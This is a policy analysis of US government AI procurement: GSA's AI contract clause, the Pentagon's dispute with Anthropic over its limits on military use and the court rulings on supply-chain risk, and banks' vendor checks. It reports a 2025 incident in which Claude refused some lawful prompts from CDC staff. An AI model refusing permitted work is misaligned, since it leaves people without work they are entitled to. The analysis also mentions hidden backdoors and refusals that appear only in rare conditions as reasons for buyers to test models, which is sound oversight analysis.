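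A developer can limit what customers do with a model through license terms, filters that run alongside the model, or training. The draft would have overridden the license terms and apparently the filters too. It did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights (the numbers it learns in training), so refusals learned in training could probably have stayed. A developer determined to keep a limit would therefore have had an incentive to train it into the model instead of using a filter, even though a trained limit is harder to adjust for one customer.

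Some of those filters guard against catastrophic misuse. Suppose a developer blocks detailed questions about making pathogens more dangerous. A government biodefense laboratory might have a lawful reason to ask them, and the draft would seemingly have required the developer to turn the filter off for it. The developer could keep the filter for everyone else, so the direct danger would depend on how well the laboratory controlled access. But the draft would have added federal civilian agencies' business to the previous section's $R_{-}$, the business a developer stands to lose by keeping a safeguard.

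The effect might have been smaller than the wording suggests, because a later paragraph allowed the agency and the vendor to revise both terms in an individual order. A large developer whose product agencies badly wanted could perhaps have negotiated its limits back in, while a small vendor would have had less chance.

The draft also troubled the industry by prohibiting AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities" and by making the main contractor responsible for every company that operated or licensed the AI behind its product. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to April 3. GSA published a revision on June 17.

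### What happened to the license and the refusal ban

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the June revision dropped both terms. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also describes GSA as pulling back from a "sweeping license".

The refusal ban and the license for any lawful purpose very probably stayed out of the text that GSA issued on September 28. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes the government's right in the final version simply as a license to use the LLM. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) and Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) compare the final version with the June draft in detail, and neither mentions the return of either provision. Lawyers writing for contractors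 are unlikely to have overlooked such a change.

The final clause still overrides a vendor's commercial terms wherever the two conflict. For example, it would override an acceptable-use policy that allowed the vendor to train on customers' documents. But without the any-lawful-purpose license, the clause contains no obvious term that conflicts with a policy against using the model for mass surveillance. An agency that wants such a license now has to negotiate for it in its own contract.

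Here is how the other main terms changed:

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental functions | Purchases in which the LLM is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Foreign AI | Ban on foreign systems and components | Preference for LLMs that US companies develop and run | Preference for US systems, plus disclosure of changes made for foreign governments |
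| Suppliers | Main contractor answers for every company behind the AI | Separate clauses for four kinds of supplier | Duties for suppliers that handle government data while doing AI work |
| Neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow the "unbiased AI principles" | Detailed mandatory duties, including a ban on introducing partisan bias | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
| Security incidents | Any confirmed or suspected incident | Any incident affecting a company that handles government data | Incidents affecting the LLM that may also affect government data |

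### What the final clause requires

GSA put the clause into force on October 19, 2026 by class deviation, which is an approved departure from the published regulations for a whole category of contracts. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) explains that GSA's purchasing staff must follow a deviation's text in place of the old regulation, and that formal rulemaking comes later. The clause applies to solicitations issued on or after the effective date. For open solicitations and existing contracts, the contracting officer decides whether to add it.

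A deviation is quicker to issue than a formal rule, but also easier to undo. Will (2026) notes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the deviation remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal regulation. A developer deciding whether to build an expensive compliance system might reasonably wonder how long the requirement will last.

The clause covers chatbots, AI agents and document tools built on LLMs when the agency is buying the AI function and its data passes through the model. It does not cover a contractor that uses a chatbot only to prepare its own invoices, or one that sells an accounting package with a minor AI feature. In those cases the clause is automatically removed from the contract unless the contracting officer says otherwise.

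When it applies, the government owns the data it submits and the outputs it receives. The vendor may not train models on that data without authorization. It must also keep the data separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ends. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the data must generally stay on agreed premises or in services authorized under FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services. The vendor must also protect records that reveal how the government works. For example, if investigators suddenly asked a chatbot hundreds of questions about one company's shipping routes, the pattern of use alone might expose an inquiry.

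The vendor also has to give several kinds of notice:

- 30 days before a material change, such as replacing the underlying LLM;
- within five business days after a model's provider announces that it is retiring the model;
- within seven days for a change that materially weakens safety guardrails, increases bias in the outputs or makes them less truthful;
- within 72 hours after learning of a material violation of the clause;
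- within 72 hours after discovering a security incident that may affect government data, with daily updates until the vendor resolves it.

The notice about guardrails is the most relevant to AI safety. It gives the agency a chance to react if a developer loosens a model's restrictions after the sale, and the government may suspend use of the LLM at any time. But the developer is still free to loosen them and only has to report material changes, which leaves the vendor some room to decide that a change was minor.

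The GSA clause's rule on security incidents is narrower than the one in M-24-18. The 2024 rule covered malfunctions that harmed people or property, whether or not any data was at risk. If an AI agent working for an agency attacked an outside company's computers but left the agency's data untouched, the GSA rule would not clearly apply, although the attack might lead the vendor to discover another breach that it had to report.

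The vendor must also provide commercially reasonable means for the government to oversee the LLM, intervene in its work and trace what it did. A system that reasons in steps or acts as an agent must make available a summary of the steps it records. MeriTalk notes that this summary need not explain the model's internal reasoning. An official could therefore see that an agent searched three databases before rejecting an application, but not necessarily why it gave one result more weight than another.

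Finally, vendors must disclose whether anyone modified the LLM at a foreign government's request or to satisfy foreign requirements. That presumably includes changes made to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Disclosure is a small burden, but the requirement puts safety work done for European regulators in the same category as foreign interference.

### A small reseller

To see how the rules on suppliers work, suppose a firm with 12 employees sells a tool that summarizes permit applications. The firm wrote the interface, but a frontier developer runs the model on its own servers. An environmental agency orders the tool through GSA for $200,000.

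The clause applies because the agency is buying the summaries and its documents go into the model. The developer handles government data while operating the AI, so the reseller has to impose the relevant duties on the developer. The reseller must also make its best efforts to check the developer before relying on it. It can show those efforts with attestations (the developer's own signed statements), audit reports or existing certifications.

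The reseller must report changes to a model it doesn't control. When the developer announces the model's retirement, the reseller has five business days to tell the agency and must make its best efforts to provide access to the successor. To switch to another company's model, the reseller must give 30 days' notice. If the developer weakens a filter, the reseller must report the change within seven days, which it can do only if someone tells it in time.

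So the reseller needs the developer to promise to pass on such information, and it may have difficulty getting that promise. If it pays the developer $30,000 a year, the developer has little reason to rewrite a standard agreement. But a developer with many such resellers might offer one set of terms for all government work. The clause would then have changed the developer's conduct through its customers' combined demand. GSA says that its September 2026 agreement for ChatGPT incorporates the agency's AI terms, which suggests that OpenAI has already accepted some version of them.

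The reseller could avoid part of the problem by downloading a model whose weights are public and running it on its own authorized servers. The model's developer would then never handle the agency's data, and the reseller would have no duties to pass on to the developer. The preference for American technology would still matter if the model came from, say, China. Will reports that the exemption from passing on foreign-control rules covers fully open models, which publish their code and training data as well as their weights, and other open-source components. It does not cover models that publish only their weights.

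When the contract ends, the reseller must return the agency's data in a standard format and then delete every copy, including backups, search indexes and any version of the model adjusted using that data. If the agency had terminated the contract because the reseller breached it, the reseller would have to pay at most 25% of the order, or $50,000, toward the cost of shutting down the system.

All this work protects the permit applicants' documents and lets the agency know when its tool changes. It also gives the frontier developer reasons to improve its data handling and its communication with resellers. It doesn't cover whether the developer tested the model for dangerous capabilities or how well it protects the weights from theft.

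### Objections and GSA's changes

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft and addressed many of them in its revisions. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and three other organizations had sent a letter objecting to the "unbiased AI principles". The final text replaced the principles with a duty to make reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the center, called the result a "significant improvement" but said that an official could still use the remaining language to "attempt to force the hand of a vendor".

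He has some reason to worry. Vendors must still supply documents related to the principles on request, and the government may test an LLM for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Developers can't know either, so they might become cautious about any behavior that an official could dislike, plausibly including safety warnings or refusals on politically sensitive subjects.

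Tillipman, whose criticism of "regulation by contract" the previous section described, responded to the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah". She said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. GSA also adopted a definition of protected usage records that closely resembles one she had proposed at its public listening session in July. The process was more open than the military contracting she had criticized, since two rounds of comments visibly changed the text.

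Contractors had mostly complained about cost and ownership. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower license in the June draft but called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. Nvidia, the chip maker, argued that obligations should fall on whoever handles the data, regardless of who wrote the model. GSA largely agreed, and the final text imposes duties only on suppliers that handle government data. GSA also confirmed that contractors keep their existing technology, and it let companies reuse reports they already file under other federal security rules if those contain substantially the same information.

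GSA did not accept every industry request. PSC had asked for a phased timetable, but the clause took effect three weeks after GSA issued it, although officers may leave existing contracts unchanged. The clause still overrides commercial agreements, and Mondaq expects complaints about this to continue. Palantir, a data company, had wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements in the final version but said parts of it could still keep technology companies out of the public sector.

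The reported changes made the clause cheaper to comply with and harder to use for political purposes, both sensible aims. Dropping the ban on refusals also removed a direct threat to some safeguards. But none of the changes that the law firms describe added a duty to reduce catastrophic risk. In the negotiation, the agency was protecting its data, vendors were protecting their business, and civil liberties groups were worried about political pressure.

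### Europe's terms and the rulemaking still to come

The European Union offers public buyers voluntary model contract clauses for AI, last updated in March 2025. For high-risk systems, the clauses follow the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy. They let buyers enforce standards that the legislature has already debated, which is closer to what Mulligan and Bamberger recommend than GSA's approach is. But they are written for uses such as screening job applicants or welfare claimants, so they too mainly address harm to the people a particular system affects.

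European officials share the American concern with who controls the technology. The European Commission has proposed "sovereignty" requirements for cloud companies that sell to public bodies, according to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog. A developer that sells to both American and European governments may eventually have to prove to each that the other can't interfere with its service. That would take money and lawyers' time without necessarily making its models safer.

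GSA planned to add its clause to the Multiple Award Schedule in a November 6, 2026 update, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. As of November 17, Legal 500 still described formal rulemaking as a separate process. That process will include another round of public comments, so anyone who wants GSA to ask about dangerous-capability tests can propose it then.

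## Defense contracts and the dispute over vendors' limits on use

GSA dropped its proposed license for every lawful use after public comments, but the Department of Defense has insisted that its AI suppliers allow every lawful use. When Anthropic kept two limits on military use of Claude, the department excluded the company from defense work, and a federal appeals court upheld that exclusion in September 2026. A developer that limits how the military uses its models can therefore lose the defense market. The department also tests models before relying on them and sets strict security rules, and those terms encourage safety.

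### The negotiations

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, mostly from facts that neither side disputed. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build AI into the department's work, and Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling at around the same time. (A ceiling is the most the department may spend, and actual spending can be far lower.)

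Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its commercial one, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting an AI system choose and attack people without a human decision. These limits did not originally stop the military from buying. While they were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

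The department's position changed in fall 2025, when it discussed putting Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Then, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth's instruction of January 9, 2026 made the "all lawful uses" term mandatory.

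Anthropic said it set the limit on lethal autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and mistakes could be grave. Better models could remove that reason. Its reason for the surveillance limit, which only a change in the law could remove, was that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. For instance, a model could combine lawfully purchased location records with public posts to profile everyone in a city, which would once have taken thousands of analysts.

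Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the talks for the department. He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call the company in real time when it needed an exception to a limit. This is probably the department's most concrete complaint. A commander with four minutes to respond to an attack can't wait for a company's lawyers. Anthropic presumably meant the exception as a concession, but having to ask for one made a fixed limit look more like a veto. The court found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond the usage policy.

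Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its own and its contractors' systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin pointed out in the order that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as a danger and the other treats it as essential.

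Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months for the Department of Defense to phase it out. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have stopped contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to defense.

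On March 4 Anthropic received formal notices under two statutes on supply-chain risk. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

### The limits OpenAI says it kept

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its published principles contain limits that look very similar to Anthropic's. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement from OpenAI that its defense contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions. On its face, this list is longer than Anthropic's.

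It isn't obvious why the department would accept these limits from one developer and punish another for them. The wording may matter. A ban on all mass surveillance restricts a customer entitled to every lawful use, while a ban on "unlawful surveillance" does not. OpenAI may also let the government interpret more of the hard cases, since its statement says that companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone". Or the department may have objected more to Anthropic's public criticism than to its terms.

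In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". OpenAI had just won the business his company lost, so his opinion is weak evidence about the contract.

Which explanation is right matters to other developers. If OpenAI's limits bind the department beyond what the law requires, a vendor can keep real limits and still sell to the military, as long as it negotiates them acceptably. If they mostly restate existing law, the department has conceded very little, and other developers should expect to lose the contract if they insist on real limits. A company's summary of its own contract isn't enough to tell which is true, because the answer depends on the exact clauses and on who decides what they mean during an operation.

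### Two statutes with different definitions

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts and filed both cases on March 9. Judge Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it on September 25.

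The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence work or to command forces. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Lin held that the statute concerns covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms. She reasoned that asking difficult questions or being stubborn in a negotiation doesn't make a supplier an adversary.

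The second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks manipulates its design and operation. "Manipulate" doesn't always imply a bad motive, so Katsas could accept that Lin had reasonably found no hostile intent under § 3252 and still uphold this designation.

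| | Designation under § 3252 | Designation under § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Why the department acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Could milder measures have worked? | The department never properly considered them | The department could choose a "clean break" |
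| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional | Harmless, because notice would not have changed the decision |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld, two to one |

The different definitions only partly explain the central disagreement. The courts also drew different conclusions about the department's motive from the same events. Lin relied heavily on timing. The department had accepted the limits for two years and negotiated politely for months, and it raised a designation only after the dispute became public. Its own memo, written by Michael, cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Katsas noted that the department had never retaliated during years of safety advocacy by the company, and that it kept trying to make a deal even after Anthropic published calls for limits on AI. Both sets of facts are consistent with a third account, in which the refusal caused the break and the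 publicity made the punishment harsher.

Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She objected to the much broader measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, for which the government conceded it had no statutory authority.

### Would Claude have failed when the military needed it?

The part of the case that matters most for AI safety is Katsas's argument about reliability, because it concerns how a developer trains its models. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage" when needed.

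Suppose the military used Claude in an air-defense system that ranks incoming threats. If the developer had trained the model to avoid taking part in autonomous attacks, the model might refuse to rank the threats, or rank them badly, in a situation that nobody had tested. Unlike a human soldier's objection, which the soldier can explain in advance, a trained refusal might appear only when an unusual combination of inputs triggers it. At the oral argument, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

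The California record weakens this worry but doesn't eliminate it. Once the department has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see the prompts. The model stays the same until the department replaces it with one it has tested and approved. So Anthropic could not have disabled a weapon in the middle of a battle, which was one of the dangers in Michael's memo. It could still train the next model to refuse certain requests, and the department might not notice if its tests didn't cover the relevant situations.

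The incidents in the two cases are modest. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of their prompts. They were using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with them to fix the problem. The developer's safeguards did interrupt lawful government work, but it wasn't a military operation, and using the government version would probably have avoided the problem.

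In the other incident, an Anthropic executive talking to another software vendor questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. Katsas thought the episode added uncertainty about whether the model would perform as expected. Lin thought it fell far short of showing that Anthropic might sabotage its own product.

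Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president, filed a brief supporting the department in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to prefer another supplier, but a less convincing reason for a designation, because the department could have ended the contract, tested the models already in use, and declined to install new ones.

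The department's remaining argument is that ordinary termination would not address the use of Claude in other contractors' products. That's a practical problem, since a defense agency may not know which model its software vendor uses. Lin noted that Michael's memo hadn't mentioned this concern and that ordinary purchasing rules appear to have ways of handling subcontractors. The D.C. Circuit was more willing to let the department avoid a slow, system-by-system review of Claude's uses.

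### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read "otherwise manipulate" without considering the words around it. The phrase ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so she would have limited it to intentionally subversive or deceptive conduct. According to MeriTalk, she wrote that a contractor in Anthropic's position would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

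The consequences she had in mind go well beyond AI. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The majority's reasoning might make that company a supply-chain risk, because it could "deny" the government access. The same could apply to any vendor that sends software updates. The department would still have to make formal findings about national security, so it couldn't lawfully designate companies arbitrarily, but the definition itself would no longer exclude many of them.

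Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to reconsider, either through the same panel or with all its judges. It argued that the majority stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to cover nearly every contractor, that the department skipped the required notice and response, that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority overlooked evidence of retaliation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the petition on November 18, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). That position is hard to reconcile with TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), in which TechNet and three other trade associations had told the court that the designation threatened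 their members' ability to sell to the government.

Two days after the government's filing, Michael repeated on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. These limits are broader than the two in the court record, according to which Anthropic had agreed to drop most of the others. He may have been describing the standard terms or an earlier stage of the talks. If the department still believes the limits are that broad, part of the dispute is about what Anthropic offered.

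### What the designation cost

The surviving designation is narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to Mondaq, it applies to contractors through the terms of individual contracts, after written direction from a defense contracting officer. A company that does defense work can still use Claude in an unrelated part of its business. Separating the two may be difficult, because the same engineers often use the same software for both military and commercial projects. National Law Review expects some contractors to remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

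In the California case, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, if left in place, would cut its revenue from defense-related customers by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It also said that over a hundred business customers had contacted it to express fear or confusion. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

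Anthropic has since said that the exclusion cost it billions in lost business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that this figure is the company's own estimate and that no court has awarded damages. Anthropic had an interest in a high figure, since it was asking courts to stop the harm. The estimate from the California case also assumed measures that Lin later struck down. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April and described the potential harm as "relatively contained", in an order quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

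Anthropic as a whole has grown since the dispute began. A funding round in February 2026 valued it at $380 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, and it raised about $81.3 billion when its shares began trading on November 19. The D.C. Circuit cited a reported valuation above $900 billion as a reason to doubt that the designation had ruined the company's reputation.

This growth shows that a frontier developer can survive the loss of its defense business, but it provides little evidence about whether the two limits attracted customers. Investors may have valued Anthropic for its coding products or its cyber capabilities, and the company might have grown faster without the dispute. Evidence of a commercial benefit would be business customers citing the limits when choosing Claude, or sales to buyers who had previously held back replacing the lost defense sales. The dispute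 has produced documented examples of customers who worried or left, but much less evidence of customers the limits attracted.

The sums also suggest that the department's power came mainly from the threatened loss of other customers rather than from its own spending. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, and a loss of even $2 billion would be 20 times that. Most of the feared damage came from other agencies and private companies leaving because the government told them to or frightened them into it.

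An earlier section used $R_{-}$ for the business a seller loses from buyers who object to a safeguard. The designation adds a second part:

$$R_{-} = K + q \cdot L$$

Here $K$ is the contract with the objecting buyer, $q$ is the chance that this buyer also punishes the seller more widely, and $L$ is the further business the seller would lose if it did. Suppose another developer has a defense contract worth $100 million a year and thinks insisting on a limit carries a 10% risk of a designation that would cost it $2 billion in further business. Its expected loss from insisting is $300 million, three times the value of the contract. The threat of a designation may therefore matter more to the developer's decision than the contract does, even if it thinks a designation is unlikely.

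Lin made a similar distinction in legal terms. A buyer that declines to purchase from someone is using contractual power, but she found that the government had used its sovereign power against Anthropic. A company that claims buyers can shape AI development should distinguish between the two powers, because few private customers could order the rest of the market to stop buying from a supplier.

The government's behavior also shows the limits of its leverage. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after talks had collapsed. When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities, in April, officials discussed working with the company, and press reports cited in the California order said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was a "separate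 national security moment". The department still went ahead with replacing Claude, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that it had nearly finished doing so for classified work. So a developer with a model that the government badly wants can keep some access to government customers during a dispute, though it may still lose the contract.

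### Limits on use and the safety of the model

Much of the public argument treated Anthropic's two limits as a test of whether the Pentagon wants safe AI. They are rules about what a customer may do, and only partly about whether the model is safe. The California order describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude, and the military version treats each of them differently:

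- Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, and some of this training carries over to the government version.
- Automated safeguards detect harmful activity in the commercial product and can sometimes intervene. In the government version they only record risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.
- The usage policy forbids certain applications. For military users this was purely a promise in a contract, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

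The dispute began over the third layer, and Anthropic could have given up both limits without affecting its testing or security work. Neither limit is a catastrophic-risk practice in the ordinary sense, although the limit on autonomous weapons comes close. People could lose control of AI by giving an unreliable system control of lethal force, and Anthropic's stated reason for the limit was that Claude was unreliable at this task.

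That reason also makes the weapons limit partly a statement about product safety. A manufacturer that says a ladder can't bear more than 150 kilograms isn't interfering in its customer's decisions. The department could fairly reply that its own engineers can judge the risk, if it tests the system for the use it intends.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling moved the dispute into the first layer. On Mondaq's reading, ordinary model training and safety guardrails can now count as manipulation if they risk denying or disrupting a function the government needs. Catastrophic-risk safeguards, such as the pathogen filter that GSA's March draft might have overridden, could count too. The department has given no sign that it would designate a developer over such a filter, and it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. But after the ruling, a developer's good intentions wouldn't protect it if the department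 did object.

A developer might respond by removing safeguards only from the government's version. Anthropic already had separate versions, and the CDC episode shows why that can be sensible. It would be more worrying if a developer weakened the training of every model to avoid an argument with one customer. A small developer has more reason to do this than a large one, because maintaining a separate version costs money.

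### Testing and security terms

The department's complaint that AI models are black boxes could become a reason to demand safer ones. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other black-box model. Any hidden biases and backdoors would therefore be as serious a danger in the models that replace Claude as in Claude itself. A buyer that took this danger seriously would want to test every supplier's models thoroughly, including for behavior that appears only in rare circumstances, and researchers who worry about loss of control want similar tests.

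Some of this testing already happens. Before the department approves a new Claude model for operational use, its staff and outside cloud companies test the model's security and performance. They give it prompts imitating real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic answers their questions but doesn't run or supervise the tests. Most civilian buyers have no comparable check on a seller's claims. But the tests mainly check whether the model works for the military, so a model can pass them and still be dangerous to outsiders in ways the department never examines.

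Security requirements probably do more for the public. Anthropic needed authorization for two demanding levels of protection for unclassified government data, in addition to its Top Secret clearance. The department also has a separate, general cybersecurity certification program for contractors. A developer that learns to protect military data from foreign intelligence services gains skills and equipment that can also help it protect its model weights, although none of these rules was written to prevent an AI catastrophe.

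Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy law, directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover theft of AI systems, tampering, poisoned training data and insider threats. Section 1533 creates a team to develop a common way of assessing the models the department uses. The value of both provisions will depend on how demanding the resulting contract terms are.

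The security provision is unusual because the buyer has a selfish reason to pay for a practice that reduces catastrophic risk. The military doesn't want an enemy to steal the model it relies on, and the public doesn't want criminals to steal it because they could remove its safeguards. A strict version of the rule would require the developer to guard the weights at its own offices as well as on the department's servers, which would benefit everyone.

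Another proposal is a Senate bill, mentioned by The Vanguard USA, on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. Broadband Breakfast reports that a June 2 executive order provides for voluntary testing run by the National Security Agency. Developers can skip a voluntary test if it would delay a release. The Pentagon could discourage that by refusing to install any model that hasn't been through the test, using the same buying power it used against Anthropic.

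## What business customers ask for and whether safety wins sales

Anthropic's business customers together spend far more with it than the Pentagon ever agreed to, and they can refuse to buy, though they can't declare a supplier a national security risk. Before signing, large companies want a lot of evidence that a developer will protect their data and keep its service running, but they have less reason to ask about catastrophic risk. Developers also compete on coding ability and price, so it's hard to tell how often the safer one wins the sale. In the best-documented case from 2026, Anthropic introduced a safeguard against misuse and redesigned it after many business customers objected.

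### What a bank asks before it signs

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to read customer complaints, check them against account records and propose refunds for staff to approve. The bank expects to pay a frontier developer about $5 million a year. Regulators hold banks responsible for managing the risks their suppliers create, so several departments can stop the purchase.

The customer's security team starts with a questionnaire, which can run to hundreds of questions, about how the developer encrypts data, which employees can read it, which other companies handle it and how soon the developer would report a breach. If the developer has a bad answer to an important question, it must fix the problem or argue about it, and the next large customer will probably raise the same point. A developer that sells to many banks therefore has a good reason to fix common weaknesses for all its customers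 at once.

The bank also asks for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines the developer's controls over its systems and data. Every report must cover security, and the developer chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. The bank will want a Type 2 report, for which the accountants check whether the controls worked over a period of months. The developer therefore has to cancel departing employees' accounts promptly, record who changes its live systems and keep proof of both. These habits could also make the model weights harder to steal, if the developer includes the systems that hold them in the examination. The accountants don't check whether the model gives dangerous answers.

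An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is more specific to AI. To get one, a company must show an outside auditor that it has an AI policy, people responsible for it, a process for assessing risks, and regular internal audits. It must also assess how its AI could affect individuals and society, so it has to at least consider harm to outsiders. But the company largely sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A developer could probably conclude that its model gives weapons-makers a little help, record why it accepts that risk, and keep the certificate.

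Next, the bank's lawyers negotiate how long the developer may keep prompts and answers. The strictest arrangement is zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't store them once the model has answered. This better protects the bank from leaks, but the developer has to run its service without a stored record of what customers typed, which makes misuse harder to detect.

Uptime commitments mostly lead a developer to buy spare computing capacity and practice recovering from failures. If the contract promises 99.9% availability, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month before the developer owes the customer a credit. This creates a small incentive against caution, because a developer that suddenly withdrew a model for dangerous behavior might owe credits to every customer. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), written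 for corporate security teams, advises companies to put caution ahead of uptime in their own systems, arguing that credits for an outage cost far less than the lawsuits and fines after a data breach.

The lawyers also want an indemnity. AI developers commonly offer one for copyright claims, which gives them a reason to check where their training data comes from and filter out copied text. They are much less willing to cover the cost of wrong answers, so the bank will bear most of the loss from mistaken refunds. Its engineers therefore have good reason to test the agent before relying on it.

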